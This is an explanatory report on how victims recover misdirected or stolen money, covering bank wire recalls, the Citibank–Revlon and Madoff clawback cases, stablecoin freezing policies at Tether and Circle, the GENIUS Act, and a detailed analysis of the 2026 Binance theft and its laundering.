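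The firm sent $42.3 million a few days later. According to Information Security Buzz, it learned of the fraud only when the real supplier asked where the money was. It went to the police on 23 July. Two days later, Interpol told the Singapore police that $39 million was frozen in a bank account in Timor-Leste. Police in Timor-Leste detained seven suspects and recovered over $2 million more, according to CPO Magazine. The two sums make up about 97% of what the firm sent. INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024) calls this Singapore's largest recovery of its kind.

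In Timor-Leste, the scammers had the money for at least part of a week but moved less than a tenth of it before the police got the account frozen. At RCBC, branch staff were still paying the money out when Bangladesh Bank's requests reached them.

Singapore used the system again, this time with Oman, in an operation that ran from January to April 2026. The two countries blocked a $6.6 million transfer by another commodity trading firm that criminals had tricked by impersonating a supplier, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026).

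### Citibank's $900 million mistake

When the recipient's bank can't or won't return a payment, the sender can sue the recipient. The best-known recent example began with a bank's mistake rather than a theft. On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest but instead used its own money to pay off the whole loan, about $900 million. It began sending recall notices the next day, according to Herrick's *Revlon Lenders Must Return $500 Million Mistaken Wire Transfer to Citibank, N.A*.

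Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to give it back, as the law firm Choate (2022) recounts. Ten asset managers, acting for the other lenders, refused to return the remaining $504 million. Citibank sued on 17 August, and the court temporarily froze the disputed money, according to SFNet's *Second Circuit Determines Agent's Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders* (2022).

New York's general rule favored Citibank, because someone who pays by mistake can usually get the money back. The lenders relied on an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed if it did not know about the mistake. New York's highest court had adopted the exception in 1991 in Banque Worms v. BankAmerica. The lenders pointed out that Citibank had paid exactly what Revlon owed and said they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such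 an error, Lincoln Daily News reports.

The judge, Jesse Furman, agreed with the lenders on 16 February 2021. A federal appeals court overturned his ruling on 8 September 2022 and called the lenders' gain a "huge windfall", according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022).

The appeals court found that the lenders were not yet entitled to the money because the loan was not due for another three years. It also found that they had good reason to be suspicious, since Revlon was in poor financial shape and had been trying to negotiate with its lenders to avoid having to repay early. According to Haynes Boone's *The Return of Normalcy in Revlon Case*, the court reasoned that a prudent investor would have asked about the sudden full repayment and discovered the error.

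Citibank won, but the case took just over two years, even though the bank knew from the first day where every dollar had gone and was suing established investment firms that weren't trying to disappear. Revlon went bankrupt while the appeal was pending, so if the 2021 ruling had stood, Citibank would probably have had to try to collect from a bankrupt company.

### How the Madoff trustee took back old payments

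A court can also take money from people who received it from a fraudster years earlier. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme for decades, reporting invented profits to his customers and paying their withdrawals out of other customers' deposits. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, and on 15 December a court appointed Irving Picard to find the money and share it out. *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard* estimates that customers had lost about $20 billion by the time of the collapse.

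Little of the money was left in the firm, so Picard sued customers who had taken out more than they put in. These lawsuits brought in most of the money he had recovered by 2018, according to Fortune (2018).

These suits are based on fraudulent transfer law. If a debtor moves assets to cheat creditors, or transfers them for too little in return while insolvent, a trustee can take them back from whoever received them. The word "fraudulent" describes the debtor's conduct, and the recipient may have done nothing wrong. Federal law covers transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and state laws often go back further.

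Suppose a customer deposited $1 million and withdrew $1.5 million before the collapse. If she knew nothing about the fraud, she can keep the first $1 million, because she gave the firm that much. The other $500,000 was somebody else's deposit, and Picard can sue her for it, subject to the time limits. If she knew about the fraud, she did not act in good faith and may have to return the first $1 million as well.

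Another customer deposited $5 million and withdrew $1 million, so he has a claim for the missing $4 million. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), an industry-funded body, reports that by February 2026 customers had received 72.848% of their approved claims, plus advances from SIPC of up to $500,000 each (SIPC, 2026). This customer would have received about $3.4 million.

Picard had recovered, or reached agreements to recover, about $15.485 billion by 21 August 2026, according to the Madoff Recovery Initiative (2026), which his office runs. After more than 17 years, that is roughly three quarters of the estimated loss. The US Justice Department paid over $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims from a separate fund of forfeited money, according to Sherwood News' *41,000 Bernie Madoff victims have now got 94% of their losses back*.

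This is a far better result than Bangladesh Bank's, but Picard had unusual advantages. Many of the people he sued had received their money under their own names and still had assets, and SIPC paid for the work, so the cost didn't come out of what he recovered. By 2018, SIPC had spent $1.6 billion on his law firm and other contractors. A company that has lost $500,000 to a hacker can't spend 17 years pursuing everyone the hacker paid.

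### When an innocent recipient can keep stolen money

The customer who kept her first $1 million benefited from a much older principle. Someone who receives stolen money in good faith, and gives equal value for it, can usually keep it. The owner of most other stolen property, such as a painting, can generally reclaim it from an innocent buyer. The law treats money differently because trade would be difficult if every shopkeeper had to investigate where a customer's banknotes came from. In Miller v Race, an English case of 1758, a robber had stolen a banknote from the mail, and an innkeeper later accepted it in the ordinary course of business. The court decided that the innkeeper was entitled to the note.

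The same reasoning applies to a wire. Suppose a hacker sends $80,000 from a company's account to a dealer in used construction machinery, and the dealer delivers an excavator worth that much. The company discovers the theft a week later. It can ask for a recall, but the dealer gave full value and knew nothing of the hack, so the dealer has a good defence if the company or a bank sues for the money. The company may have a claim to the excavator, since the thief bought it with the company's money, but the company would have to find the excavator first.

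The dealer would have a weaker defence if there were warning signs, such as a buyer who couldn't explain their connection to the company that sent the payment. The Revlon appeal cited a 1919 New York court ruling that someone with reasonable grounds for suspicion should inquire, according to Midpage's *In Re* (2022). The dealer would also have little defence for keeping most of the money if the excavator were worth only $10,000.

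If the thief had used a stolen card instead, a chargeback would probably have cost the dealer the $80,000, even if the dealer had acted in good faith. The payment method determines which innocent party loses the money, but either way the thief has the excavator, at least until someone finds it.

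## How stablecoin issuers freeze tokens

The dealer who sold the excavator could probably keep the $80,000, but would be less safe if the thief had paid in USDT or USDC. The issuer can freeze those tokens even after several honest people have held them. If it did, the dealer would have to get the issuer or a court to lift the freeze.

### The list of blocked addresses

A stablecoin's smart contract stores the balance of every address and a list of addresses that the issuer has blocked. When a thief signs a transfer of USDC, the contract checks whether the sending address is on the list. It lowers the thief's balance and raises the recipient's only if the address isn't there.

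To freeze the money, Circle signs a transaction that adds the thief's address to the list. Only a key that Circle controls can authorise this change. Once the blockchain has processed the transaction, any attempt by the thief to transfer USDC will fail, and the 500,000 USDC will stay at that address. The thief's private key still works, so the thief can still move any ether or USDT held there.

The block covers all of that stablecoin at the address, since the issuer can't pick out individual tokens. Under Circle's policy, a blocked address can neither send nor receive USDC. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a comparison of conventional and blockchain finance, says that a blocked address can still receive USDT, so someone who pays it by mistake loses the use of that money too.

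Many people may keep their tokens in one pool, at an address that a program controls. If stolen tokens arrive there, the issuer can't block them without blocking everyone else's. Circle reserves the right to object to a court order to block such an address if it thinks the block would threaten USDC itself.

### Destroying frozen tokens and issuing new ones

Tether's contract also lets the company destroy the tokens at a blocked address. Tether can then create the same number of new tokens and send them to the police or the victim, so stolen funds can be recovered without the thief's private key. The number of tokens in circulation doesn't change, so Tether needs no extra reserves.

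Tether has reissued $1.1 billion of illicitly obtained tokens, according to *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Tether also told the ICIJ that it had helped to freeze about $4.7 billion, so the reissued tokens are a little under a quarter of that amount. Some victims may still be waiting for their money, because the new tokens often go to the police first.

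Tether uses the same method to correct mistakes, such as when a customer sends tokens to an address that nobody controls. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines USDT and USDC freezes on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. It reports that Tether destroyed $24.8 million of tokens in recoveries the company began itself.

Circle says it cannot invalidate frozen USDC and issue replacements. Around May 2025 a stranger texted a man in Walworth County, Wisconsin, led him to believe they were in a relationship, and persuaded him to put savings into a fake investment platform. In August a court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, and Circle did so immediately. In December a judge ordered it to invalidate those tokens and send the same number of new ones to the sheriff's office. Circle replied that it had no "ability to invalidate and reissue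 such USDC", and prosecutors charged the company with a misdemeanour, ICIJ reports. Circle called the charge meritless and disputed the court's jurisdiction.

Joshua Cooper-Duckett, who traces stolen cryptocurrency for a living, told the consortium that Circle could update its code, but Circle may not need to. In its court filing, Circle disclosed a general agreement with federal prosecutors on "a mechanism for compensating victims". Circle would leave the old tokens blocked forever, which has the same effect as destroying them, and would apparently issue new ones of equal value. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that court filings over the October 2026 Binance theft describe a similar plan, in which Circle would create replacement tokens if prosecutors win.

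Circle earns interest on the reserves behind its tokens, including frozen ones, and New York prosecutors have suggested that this is a reason for its reluctance. Circle had at least 119 million USDC frozen. At 4% interest, the reserves behind that amount would earn under $5 million a year, which is small for a company worth $17 billion, so the interest probably isn't the main explanation.

### Who can ask for a freeze

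Tether sometimes freezes tokens without a court order. Police forces and other agencies can ask it to block an address, often before any legal proceedings have begun, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. Tether works with more than 340 such agencies in 65 countries. Since December 2023 it has also frozen wallets connected to people and organisations on the sanctions list kept by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). It sometimes acts on its own analysis of the blockchain, without any request.

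Circle's policy is to refuse requests to freeze tokens, with two exceptions. It will block an address if not blocking it would threaten the security of USDC, for example after someone stole the keys that create new tokens. It will also block an address to comply with a law or with a legal order from a court or authority that has jurisdiction over Circle. A robbed company therefore can't get a freeze just by proving to Circle that the tokens are stolen. In January 2026, prosecutors in New York complained to US senators that Circle had turned down police requests that came without a court order.

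Circle says this policy protects its users from "arbitrary or politically motivated interference". But its terms of use give it more freedom, allowing it to block addresses that it decides, in its "sole discretion", may have links to illegal activity, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*. Circle could therefore act on a victim's word, at least under its own contract.

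### How long a freeze takes, and what escapes

Circle can block an address with a single transaction. Tether needs at least two steps. One key holder proposes the freeze, others approve it, and the block takes effect only when they carry it out. This presumably protects users against a rogue employee or a stolen key, but the tokens can still be moved until the block takes effect. Wu and colleagues measured a median delay of 5.3 hours and found 116 cases in which holders moved money during the delay. These totaled $73.7 million, about 5% of the $1.41 billion that Tether's freezes caught in their data.

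The compliance firm AMLBot arrived at a similar figure in *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals*. It counted over $78 million that left addresses on Ethereum and Tron, another blockchain, before Tether's freezes took effect. In its main example, the gap was 44 minutes.

A freeze can also fail or be delayed after the issuer sends it, because it is an ordinary transaction that needs a fee and has to wait for a place in a block. Eight of Tether's freezes failed between October 2021 and February 2024 because Tether had not allowed enough for the fee. Another freeze waited more than three hours while 100,000 USDT left the address.

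These technical delays account for only a small part of the money that escapes. Holders moved about $177 million of USDT out of addresses in the last 26.5 hours before a freeze, but they moved $1.55 billion in the 88 days before that. When the freezes took effect, 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were already empty. Wu and colleagues treat the earlier transfers as attempts to escape a freeze the holders expected. Some of those transfers were probably ordinary spending, and the total may count the same money more than once if it passed through several blocked addresses. Even so, issuers would probably catch more money by deciding sooner to freeze an address than by signing the freeze transaction faster.

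Someone who moves tokens before the issuer freezes them may still lose them. At least $309 million of the money that Wu and colleagues followed went to exchanges that check their customers' identities and can lock their accounts. The researchers could not identify who received most of the rest.

A blockchain doesn't show how long an issuer took to decide. For Circle, this is often the longest part of a freeze, because police first have to get a court order. Scott Simons, a detective in Milwaukee County, told the journalists' consortium that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle refused a request or received the court order too late. The Wisconsin victim was fortunate that his tokens were still in the scammer's wallet in August.

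### How much the issuers have frozen

On 23 April 2026, Tether announced that it had frozen $344 million in two addresses at the request of US authorities (Tether, 2026). The freeze brought its worldwide total to more than $4.4 billion, including over $2.1 billion frozen in cooperation with US authorities, according to yyctrader's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. Tether put the number of cases at more than 2,300.

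Independent counts are lower. Coinspeaker's *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash* puts Tether's frozen tokens at about $1.6 billion in spring 2026. That is close to what Wu and colleagues found on Ethereum alone, so the figure may leave out Tron, where Tether made the $344 million freeze.

| Period | Tether | Circle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2021 | 449 addresses | 8 addresses | *CeFi vs. DeFi* |
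| To August 2025, Ethereum only | $1.41bn at 1,990 addresses | $108m at 123 addresses | Wu and colleagues |
| To March 2026 | about $1.6bn at over 2,500 addresses | about $110m at 372 addresses | Coinspeaker |
| To April 2026 | over $4.4bn | – | yyctrader |
| 2026 | about $4.7bn | at least $119m | ICIJ |

Wu and colleagues' figures exclude blocks that the issuer later lifted and addresses that showed no sign of belonging to someone who might flee, such as shared pools. By any of these counts, Tether has frozen more than ten times as much as Circle. Tether's USDT was only about twice the size of Circle's USDC on Ethereum in February 2026, so most of the difference must come from policy or from who uses each token. A single theft can change the totals a great deal. After the Binance theft, Circle froze 823 million USDC, almost seven times the $119 million shown for Circle in the last row.

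### What the GENIUS Act requires

The US Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025) will soon let a US company issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to obey any "lawful order" and does so. The Act defines this as a final and valid order under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or prevent the transfer of tokens. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Issuers will also need procedures to block and reject transactions that break federal or state law.

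Foreign issuers, too, must be able and willing to obey lawful orders before exchanges may offer their stablecoins in the United States.

These rules would make it hard for Circle to argue in federal court that it can't destroy tokens in someone else's wallet. They might not have helped the man in Wisconsin, because his warrant came from a state judge and the definition covers only orders under federal law. The definition also doesn't mention issuing new tokens to a victim, so an issuer could obey an order to burn stolen tokens without replacing them.

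The Act became law on 18 July 2025 but takes effect on 18 January 2027. Until then, issuers must still obey existing sanctions law and ordinary court orders. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published its final rule in October 2026, to take effect on the same day as the Act. That rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

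The Treasury had proposed that separate rule in April, in FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). Issuers would have to be able to block transfers between people who have never been their customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. This matters for stolen tokens because a thief has usually taken them from another holder and has no account with the issuer. The Treasury proposed to give issuers 12 months after the final rule, so the detailed duties are unlikely to apply before late 2027.

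### Wrongful freezes and the difficulty of appeal

On 23 March 2026 Circle blocked 16 addresses belonging to businesses, none of them under sanctions or identified as hackers. It was obeying a sealed order from a US civil court and did not warn the owners, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. One address belonged to the DFINITY Foundation's bridge, a program that moves tokens between blockchains. Thousands of people with no connection to the lawsuit used the bridge and could no longer withdraw USDC to Ethereum.

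Within days Circle unblocked one of the 16 wallets, which held about 131,000 USDC and was linked to a site called Goated.com, according to The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash*. Circle did not explain why. Industry groups asked it to be more open about how it makes such decisions.

Circle can say it was following a court order. Outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified because it was sealed. But the episode weakens the argument that waiting for a court protects users, since these owners had no chance to respond before Circle imposed the block. Circle's policy says it may lift a block once the court or authority formally confirms that the order no longer applies. A business in this position therefore has to go to the court while its money stays frozen.

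Someone whose tokens Tether has frozen may have no court order to challenge. The GENIUS Act's right of review applies to lawful orders, and does not appear to cover a freeze that Tether makes on its own initiative or after an informal police request. It can also be hard to find out why a freeze happened. Of the 2,113 addresses they examined most closely, Wu and colleagues could match only 41 to the US sanctions list and another 139 to public court records.

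Issuers sometimes reverse a block. By August 2025, Circle had lifted 102 of its 341 blocks on Ethereum, though some of these may have been tests. Tether had lifted only 8 of 449 by 2021. Keeping tokens in a private wallet instead of at an exchange does not stop the issuer from freezing them, as hongkong-fintech.hk's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) warns businesses.

### Political freezes

In January 2026 Tether blocked $182 million in wallets linked to PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. It was Tether's largest freeze up to that point, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, a paper on emergency powers in blockchain systems. The paper raises the concern that people use stablecoins as neutral money even though a private company decides whose tokens work.

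Circle partly answers this objection by insisting on a legal order, which takes the decision away from the company. Politics still affects the decision, because the US government chooses whom to sanction for reasons of foreign policy, and Circle has to obey those sanctions just as Tether does. A user in a country on bad terms with the US faces much the same risk with either token.

### Complaints that issuers acted too slowly

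Critics made the opposite complaint after a theft from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading platform, in spring 2026, accusing Circle of failing to freeze stolen USDC in time. Circle's chief executive replied in April that the company freezes tokens only when a court or law enforcement directs it to (Miller, 2026, *Circle's CEO Justifies USDC Freeze Policy Amid Rising Criticism*). The policy is consistent, but it makes the speed of a freeze depend on how quickly somebody can get the authorities to act. Circle froze tokens in about 40 minutes after the Binance theft, which was too large to overlook, but a person who has lost $50,000 can't expect the same response.

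Tether has faced similar criticism despite its looser rules. Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, used USDT to move at least $1.4 billion, some of it after the United States had named the group a money laundering organisation. Huione kept sending large sums from its wallets while US authorities moved to cut it off from the financial system, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*. Tether said it "unequivocally condemns the illegal use of stablecoins". It could have blocked Huione's wallets without a court order, so the lack of one does not explain the delay.

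## The October 2026 Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 a thief took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. A little over half of the money was in stablecoins, which their issuers could freeze. Most of the rest was in native coins such as bitcoin and ether, which no company could freeze. The case is close to a natural experiment because the same thief took both kinds of asset from the same victim on the same night.

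The FBI and Binance attribute the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). North Korea denies involvement. The thief emptied Binance's hot wallets, which an exchange keeps connected to the internet so that it can pay customers quickly. Chowdhary reported that Binance found no evidence that any private keys had leaked. The thief had instead gained access to the system that signs orders with the keys. The blockchains therefore received correctly signed orders and carried them out, much as the New York Fed did with the orders from Dhaka.

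### The first four hours

The firms that traced the money measure from different starting times. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) puts the first withdrawals at about 20:20 UTC. Elliptic says the withdrawals ran from 20:05 to 23:56, according to 蕃新聞's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. TRM Labs counts from the "main sweep", which its freeze times place at about 20:24. Novaknown reports that most of the money left within about 20 minutes.

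| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:20 | Money starts to leave Binance |
| about 20:24 | Main sweep, by TRM Labs' count |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a security researcher, warns Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971 million USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance announces a "potential security issue" |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its stablecoin, RLUSD |
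| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its stablecoin, USD1 |
| 23:56 | Withdrawals end, by Elliptic's count |
| 00:08 | A committee of the Arbitrum blockchain moves about $30 million out of the thief's wallet |

*Inside the hour that froze $2.3 billion* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives the times of Monahan's warning and Binance's announcement. Chainalysis says only that the freezes had started by 21:14. The thief had between 37 and 56 minutes before the first freeze, depending on which times are used.

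Tether froze funds 23 minutes after the warning, whereas its earlier freezes usually took several hours. Circle, which normally waits for a legal order, said it was acting "in coordination with law enforcement". Both companies froze most of their eventual totals before Binance told the public that anything was wrong.

Estimates of the total differ too. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) lists $6.43 billion from Elliptic, $6.36 billion from TRM Labs and $6.34 billion from Binance, and attributes the gap to different ways of valuing the assets. Prices were also moving, and the assets TRM Labs valued at $6.36 billion were worth $6.23 billion by the time it reported, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026).

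The reported total of frozen money rose overnight and later fell. Binance reported $2.54 billion at 23:35, and TRM Labs reported $2.7 billion an hour later. Binance then announced about $3 billion, but lowered this to $2.85 billion in its report of 3 November. The frozen share of the stolen money was 42% by TRM Labs' figures, 44% by Elliptic's ($2.85 billion of $6.43 billion) and 45% by Binance's.

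### What each company could stop

The frozen share of 42% to 45% is an average of two very different results. The table breaks the share down by asset, combining TRM Labs' count from the night of the theft, as Novaknown gives it, with Elliptic's figures from 2 November.

| Asset | Amount taken | Who could stop it | When they did | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | about $2.5bn | Tether | from 21:01 | about $730m |
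| USDC | about $825m | Circle | from 21:04 | nothing reported |
| RLUSD | about $89m | Ripple | 22:01 | $48m |
| USD1 | at least $28m | World Liberty Financial | from 22:10 | nothing reported |
| Ether | see below | nobody, apart from 8,426 coins on Arbitrum | 00:08 | at least 420,000 coins, including some bought that night |
| Bitcoin | 18,270 coins, about $1.4bn | nobody | – | all of it |
| XRP | 233.5m coins, about $296m | nobody | – | all of it |

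The USDT figure combines about $1.77 billion that Tether froze with about $728 million that Elliptic found the thief had swapped or borrowed against before the freezes. The ether figure is less certain because the thief was buying more ether while the theft was still going on. TRM Labs counted more than 420,000 coins held by the thief that night. Elliptic's figures imply about 625,000 a few days later, since it found 68,700 in small wallets and said the nine largest held the other 89%.

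The issuers' freezes in the table add up to about $2.66 billion, or 77% of the $3.46 billion that Elliptic says was stolen in stablecoins. Of the $2.97 billion stolen in other assets, only the $30 million on Arbitrum, or 1%, was out of the thief's reach by the next morning. (A later section describes the emergency powers that Arbitrum's committee has over that blockchain.) Elliptic's higher frozen total suggests that exchanges and other companies froze perhaps another $160 million over the following days.

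Ripple offers the cleanest comparison because it deals with one asset of each kind. It issues RLUSD and could freeze it. It is also the company most closely associated with XRP, a native coin, but it cannot block an XRP address. The thief took $296 million of XRP in the first four minutes. The XRP then stayed publicly visible at one address while Ripple froze a much smaller sum in RLUSD. On 2 November the thief moved the XRP to six new addresses.

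Speed mattered as well, though only for assets that somebody could freeze. Circle froze its tokens at 21:04, before the thief had swapped any of them. Ripple acted 57 minutes later, after the thief had sold more than half of the RLUSD. A faster response would have made no difference for bitcoin. Novaknown makes the same point with the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. Nearly all of the stolen money was ether, and weeks later companies had frozen about 3% of it.

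### What it cost to get out of stablecoins

The thief evidently expected the freezes. According to Chainalysis, the thief moved $500 million of stablecoins to one wallet and raced to swap them for ether. In nearly 20 minutes, the thief swapped $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether, a loss of 12%. Ten minutes later, the thief gave up on swapping the other $175 million and scattered it across other wallets.

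TRM Labs' figures for the same trades agree. The thief received about 122,300 ether for about 325 million USDT, paying roughly $2,650 a coin when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350. Professional traders bought the USDT and could set the price because the thief had only minutes to sell.

Borrowing cost the thief even more. The thief deposited 59.9 million USDT with an automated lending service and borrowed 19,762 ether against it, worth about $46 million. If the thief never intended to repay, the loan was in effect a sale of the deposit at a discount of about 23%. The lending service later froze the markets involved.

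Bitquery, a blockchain data company, analyzed each trade and found that the thief lost about $119 million to bad prices. If those trades included all of the $786 million in stablecoins that Elliptic says escaped, the average loss was about 15%. None of the $119 million went to Binance. About half went to arbitrage traders and their bots, which profit from price differences between markets, $29.5 million went to the people who assemble and validate blocks, and $20.2 million went to those who had supplied the markets with tokens.

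A loss of 12% or 15% is small compared with losing everything to a freeze, so the thief had good reason to sell as much as possible. The limit was how much the market would buy. The main swaps ran at about $16 million a minute. At that rate, converting all $3.46 billion would have taken more than three and a half hours even if the price had held, which it surely wouldn't have, and the issuers needed about an hour to freeze the tokens. A thief who broke in faster or planned the swaps better would still have had to find buyers for billions of dollars of stolen tokens before the freezes.

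The traders who bought the USDT may not be entirely safe either, because a seller who accepts a 12% loss for no obvious reason is a warning sign that would weaken a good-faith defence in court.

### What falling prices did to the unspent coins

The thief's ether couldn't be frozen, but its price fell over the next month. The table values the thief's bitcoin and XRP, and the 420,000 ether that TRM Labs counted, at three sets of market prices.

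| Holding | 30 October | Late November | 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,270 bitcoin | $1,433m | $1,067m | $1,111m |
| 420,000 ether | $941m | $670m | $716m |
| 233.5m XRP | $294m | $209m | $222m |
| Total | $2,668m | $1,947m | $2,048m |

The October prices come from Basis Desk's *TRM Labs Links $6.36B Binance Exploit to North Korea* (2026), the late November ones from CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026), and the December ones from Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). The calculation treats the coins as unspent throughout. The bitcoin was unspent until at least 20 November, but some of the ether was spent.

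By 1 December the holdings had lost about $620 million, or 23% of their value, which is five times what the thief lost on bad trades. The 122,300 ether that the thief had bought with $325 million of stablecoins was by then worth $208 million, so escaping Tether's freeze had cost the thief 36% of the $325 million, up from 12%.

These losses are on paper, and a state that can wait for years may sell at a better or worse price. The thief could not hold a large sum that was both stable in value and safe from a freeze, because the stable tokens had issuers that could freeze them.

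The price fall also complicates Binance's accounts. Radar Digital reports that by 13 November Binance had replaced all the missing assets with its own money and two insurance funds, so its customers did not bear the loss. If Binance recovers the stolen bitcoin, it will get back the same number of coins, but their value will depend on the price that day.

### Swaps and mixers

For the first two and a half weeks the thief mostly spread the money around. By 2 November Elliptic had followed it to about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains. The busiest route was Tron, where each stolen dollar was transferred about nine times on average. But the large holdings of ether and bitcoin had not moved since the first days, and only about 28 bitcoin, worth $2.2 million, had gone through a mixer.

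By 7 November Elliptic had traced about $175 million into roughly 2,300 newly bought bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Between 17 and 20 November the thief emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets, moving about 488,000 ether worth $860 million. Most of it went to new addresses, but the thief converted about $70 million into bitcoin through THORChain, an exchange service that runs on a network of computers and doesn't check its customers' identities.

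The thief sent some of this bitcoin through coinjoins, which combine several people's coins in one transaction so that observers can't easily tell whose coins went where. Coinjoins do the job of a mixer without anyone taking custody of the money. By 20 November at least 2,310 bitcoin, worth $149 million, had gone through coinjoins, about 90% of it in the previous four days. A week later the coinjoin total had reached $342 million, or about 5% of everything stolen, and more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). Elliptic cautions that the THORChain total may count some money twice.

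On 31 October the FBI published the thief's addresses and asked crypto services, including the operators of THORChain's network, to block them. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called it "pretty extraordinary" for the FBI to single out a service. The request had little visible effect. According to its website, THORChain does not censor transactions, and TRM Labs estimates that the service earned up to $1 million in fees from swaps of the stolen money. THORChain co-founder Chad Barraford argued in a video that criminals would find another place to trade if it shut down. But the thief's alternatives would probably be slower or more expensive, or the thief would already be using them.

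Falling prices explain some of the apparent progress in laundering. Elliptic found $3.24 billion in addresses linked to the theft on 2 November and $2.35 billion on 20 November, a drop of 27%. Most of that drop occurred because bitcoin and ether each lost about a fifth of their value between those dates.

None of these steps produces money that a shop or an arms dealer would accept. Elliptic expects the launderers to sell bitcoin in small batches through over-the-counter brokers, who arrange private sales. By 20 November, it had seen few signs of a final conversion into cash. Redbord expects the process to take months or years. He pointed out that North Korea doesn't need to cash out much to profit, since the whole haul equals about a sixth of the country's estimated yearly output. The 5% that has gone through coinjoins would equal nearly 1% of that output.

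It is also unclear how much of the money North Korea still controls. Elliptic thinks North Korea very probably still controls the unmoved coins, but the coins now moving may belong to Chinese underground bankers who have taken over the laundering. Blockchain records can't confirm this. If Elliptic is right, the bankers will have taken a cut, as the casinos and money changers may have done in Manila.

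### Did the thieves use AI?

Accounts of AI's part in the theft differ, partly because they concern different stages of it. Binance reported on 3 November that the attackers had used a compromised employee's computer and the company's internal AI tool on 20 October to reach two engineers who worked on its wallets. According to Chowdhary, Binance added that its investigation did not establish that an AI model had planned or carried out the theft by itself.

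Greig reports that several security firms saw novel, automated laundering methods. Elliptic saw transactions at fixed intervals and in preset amounts, and failed transactions repeated without change. New techniques appeared in stages, hours apart, with pauses that looked like the breaks in a human working day. Elliptic took this as a sign that people were supervising ordinary scripts, and found "no evidence" of AI agents making decisions, according to 蕃新聞.

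Elliptic's argument is persuasive for the laundering, because an AI agent deciding each step would probably not blindly repeat a failed transaction. But the evidence is limited to what a blockchain records, and a script written by an AI model can produce exactly the same transactions as one written by a person. The thieves could therefore have used AI to prepare their software without leaving any trace that Elliptic could find.

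A more capable AI might not have kept more of the money. Better software could have made the swaps more efficient and saved some of the $119 million, but it could not have stopped Tether from freezing $1.77 billion. Keeping the bitcoin took no cleverness, since the thief only divided it among 19 addresses on the night of the theft and then left it alone.

### Who gets the frozen money

Binance was still waiting for nearly all of the frozen money at the start of December, because the issuers wanted court authorization before handing the tokens to anyone.

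By 12 November, US prosecutors had obtained court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the stolen assets. On 23 November they filed a forfeiture action over $1.1 billion. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) also gives a larger figure, $2.9 billion, for assets that the United States helped freeze, seize or return. That total mixes frozen money with recovered money and presumably includes the $1.1 billion.

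Binance meanwhile went to court itself, in the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial zone with its own courts. On 18 November it won a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion, though nobody had necessarily located that much. The order covers about 26,000 listed addresses, and Binance can update the list. It also required 18 companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep about $2.85 billion frozen, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026). Basis Desk, whose articles are AI-generated, adds that the order gave these companies the legal basis they had asked for before they would return anything.

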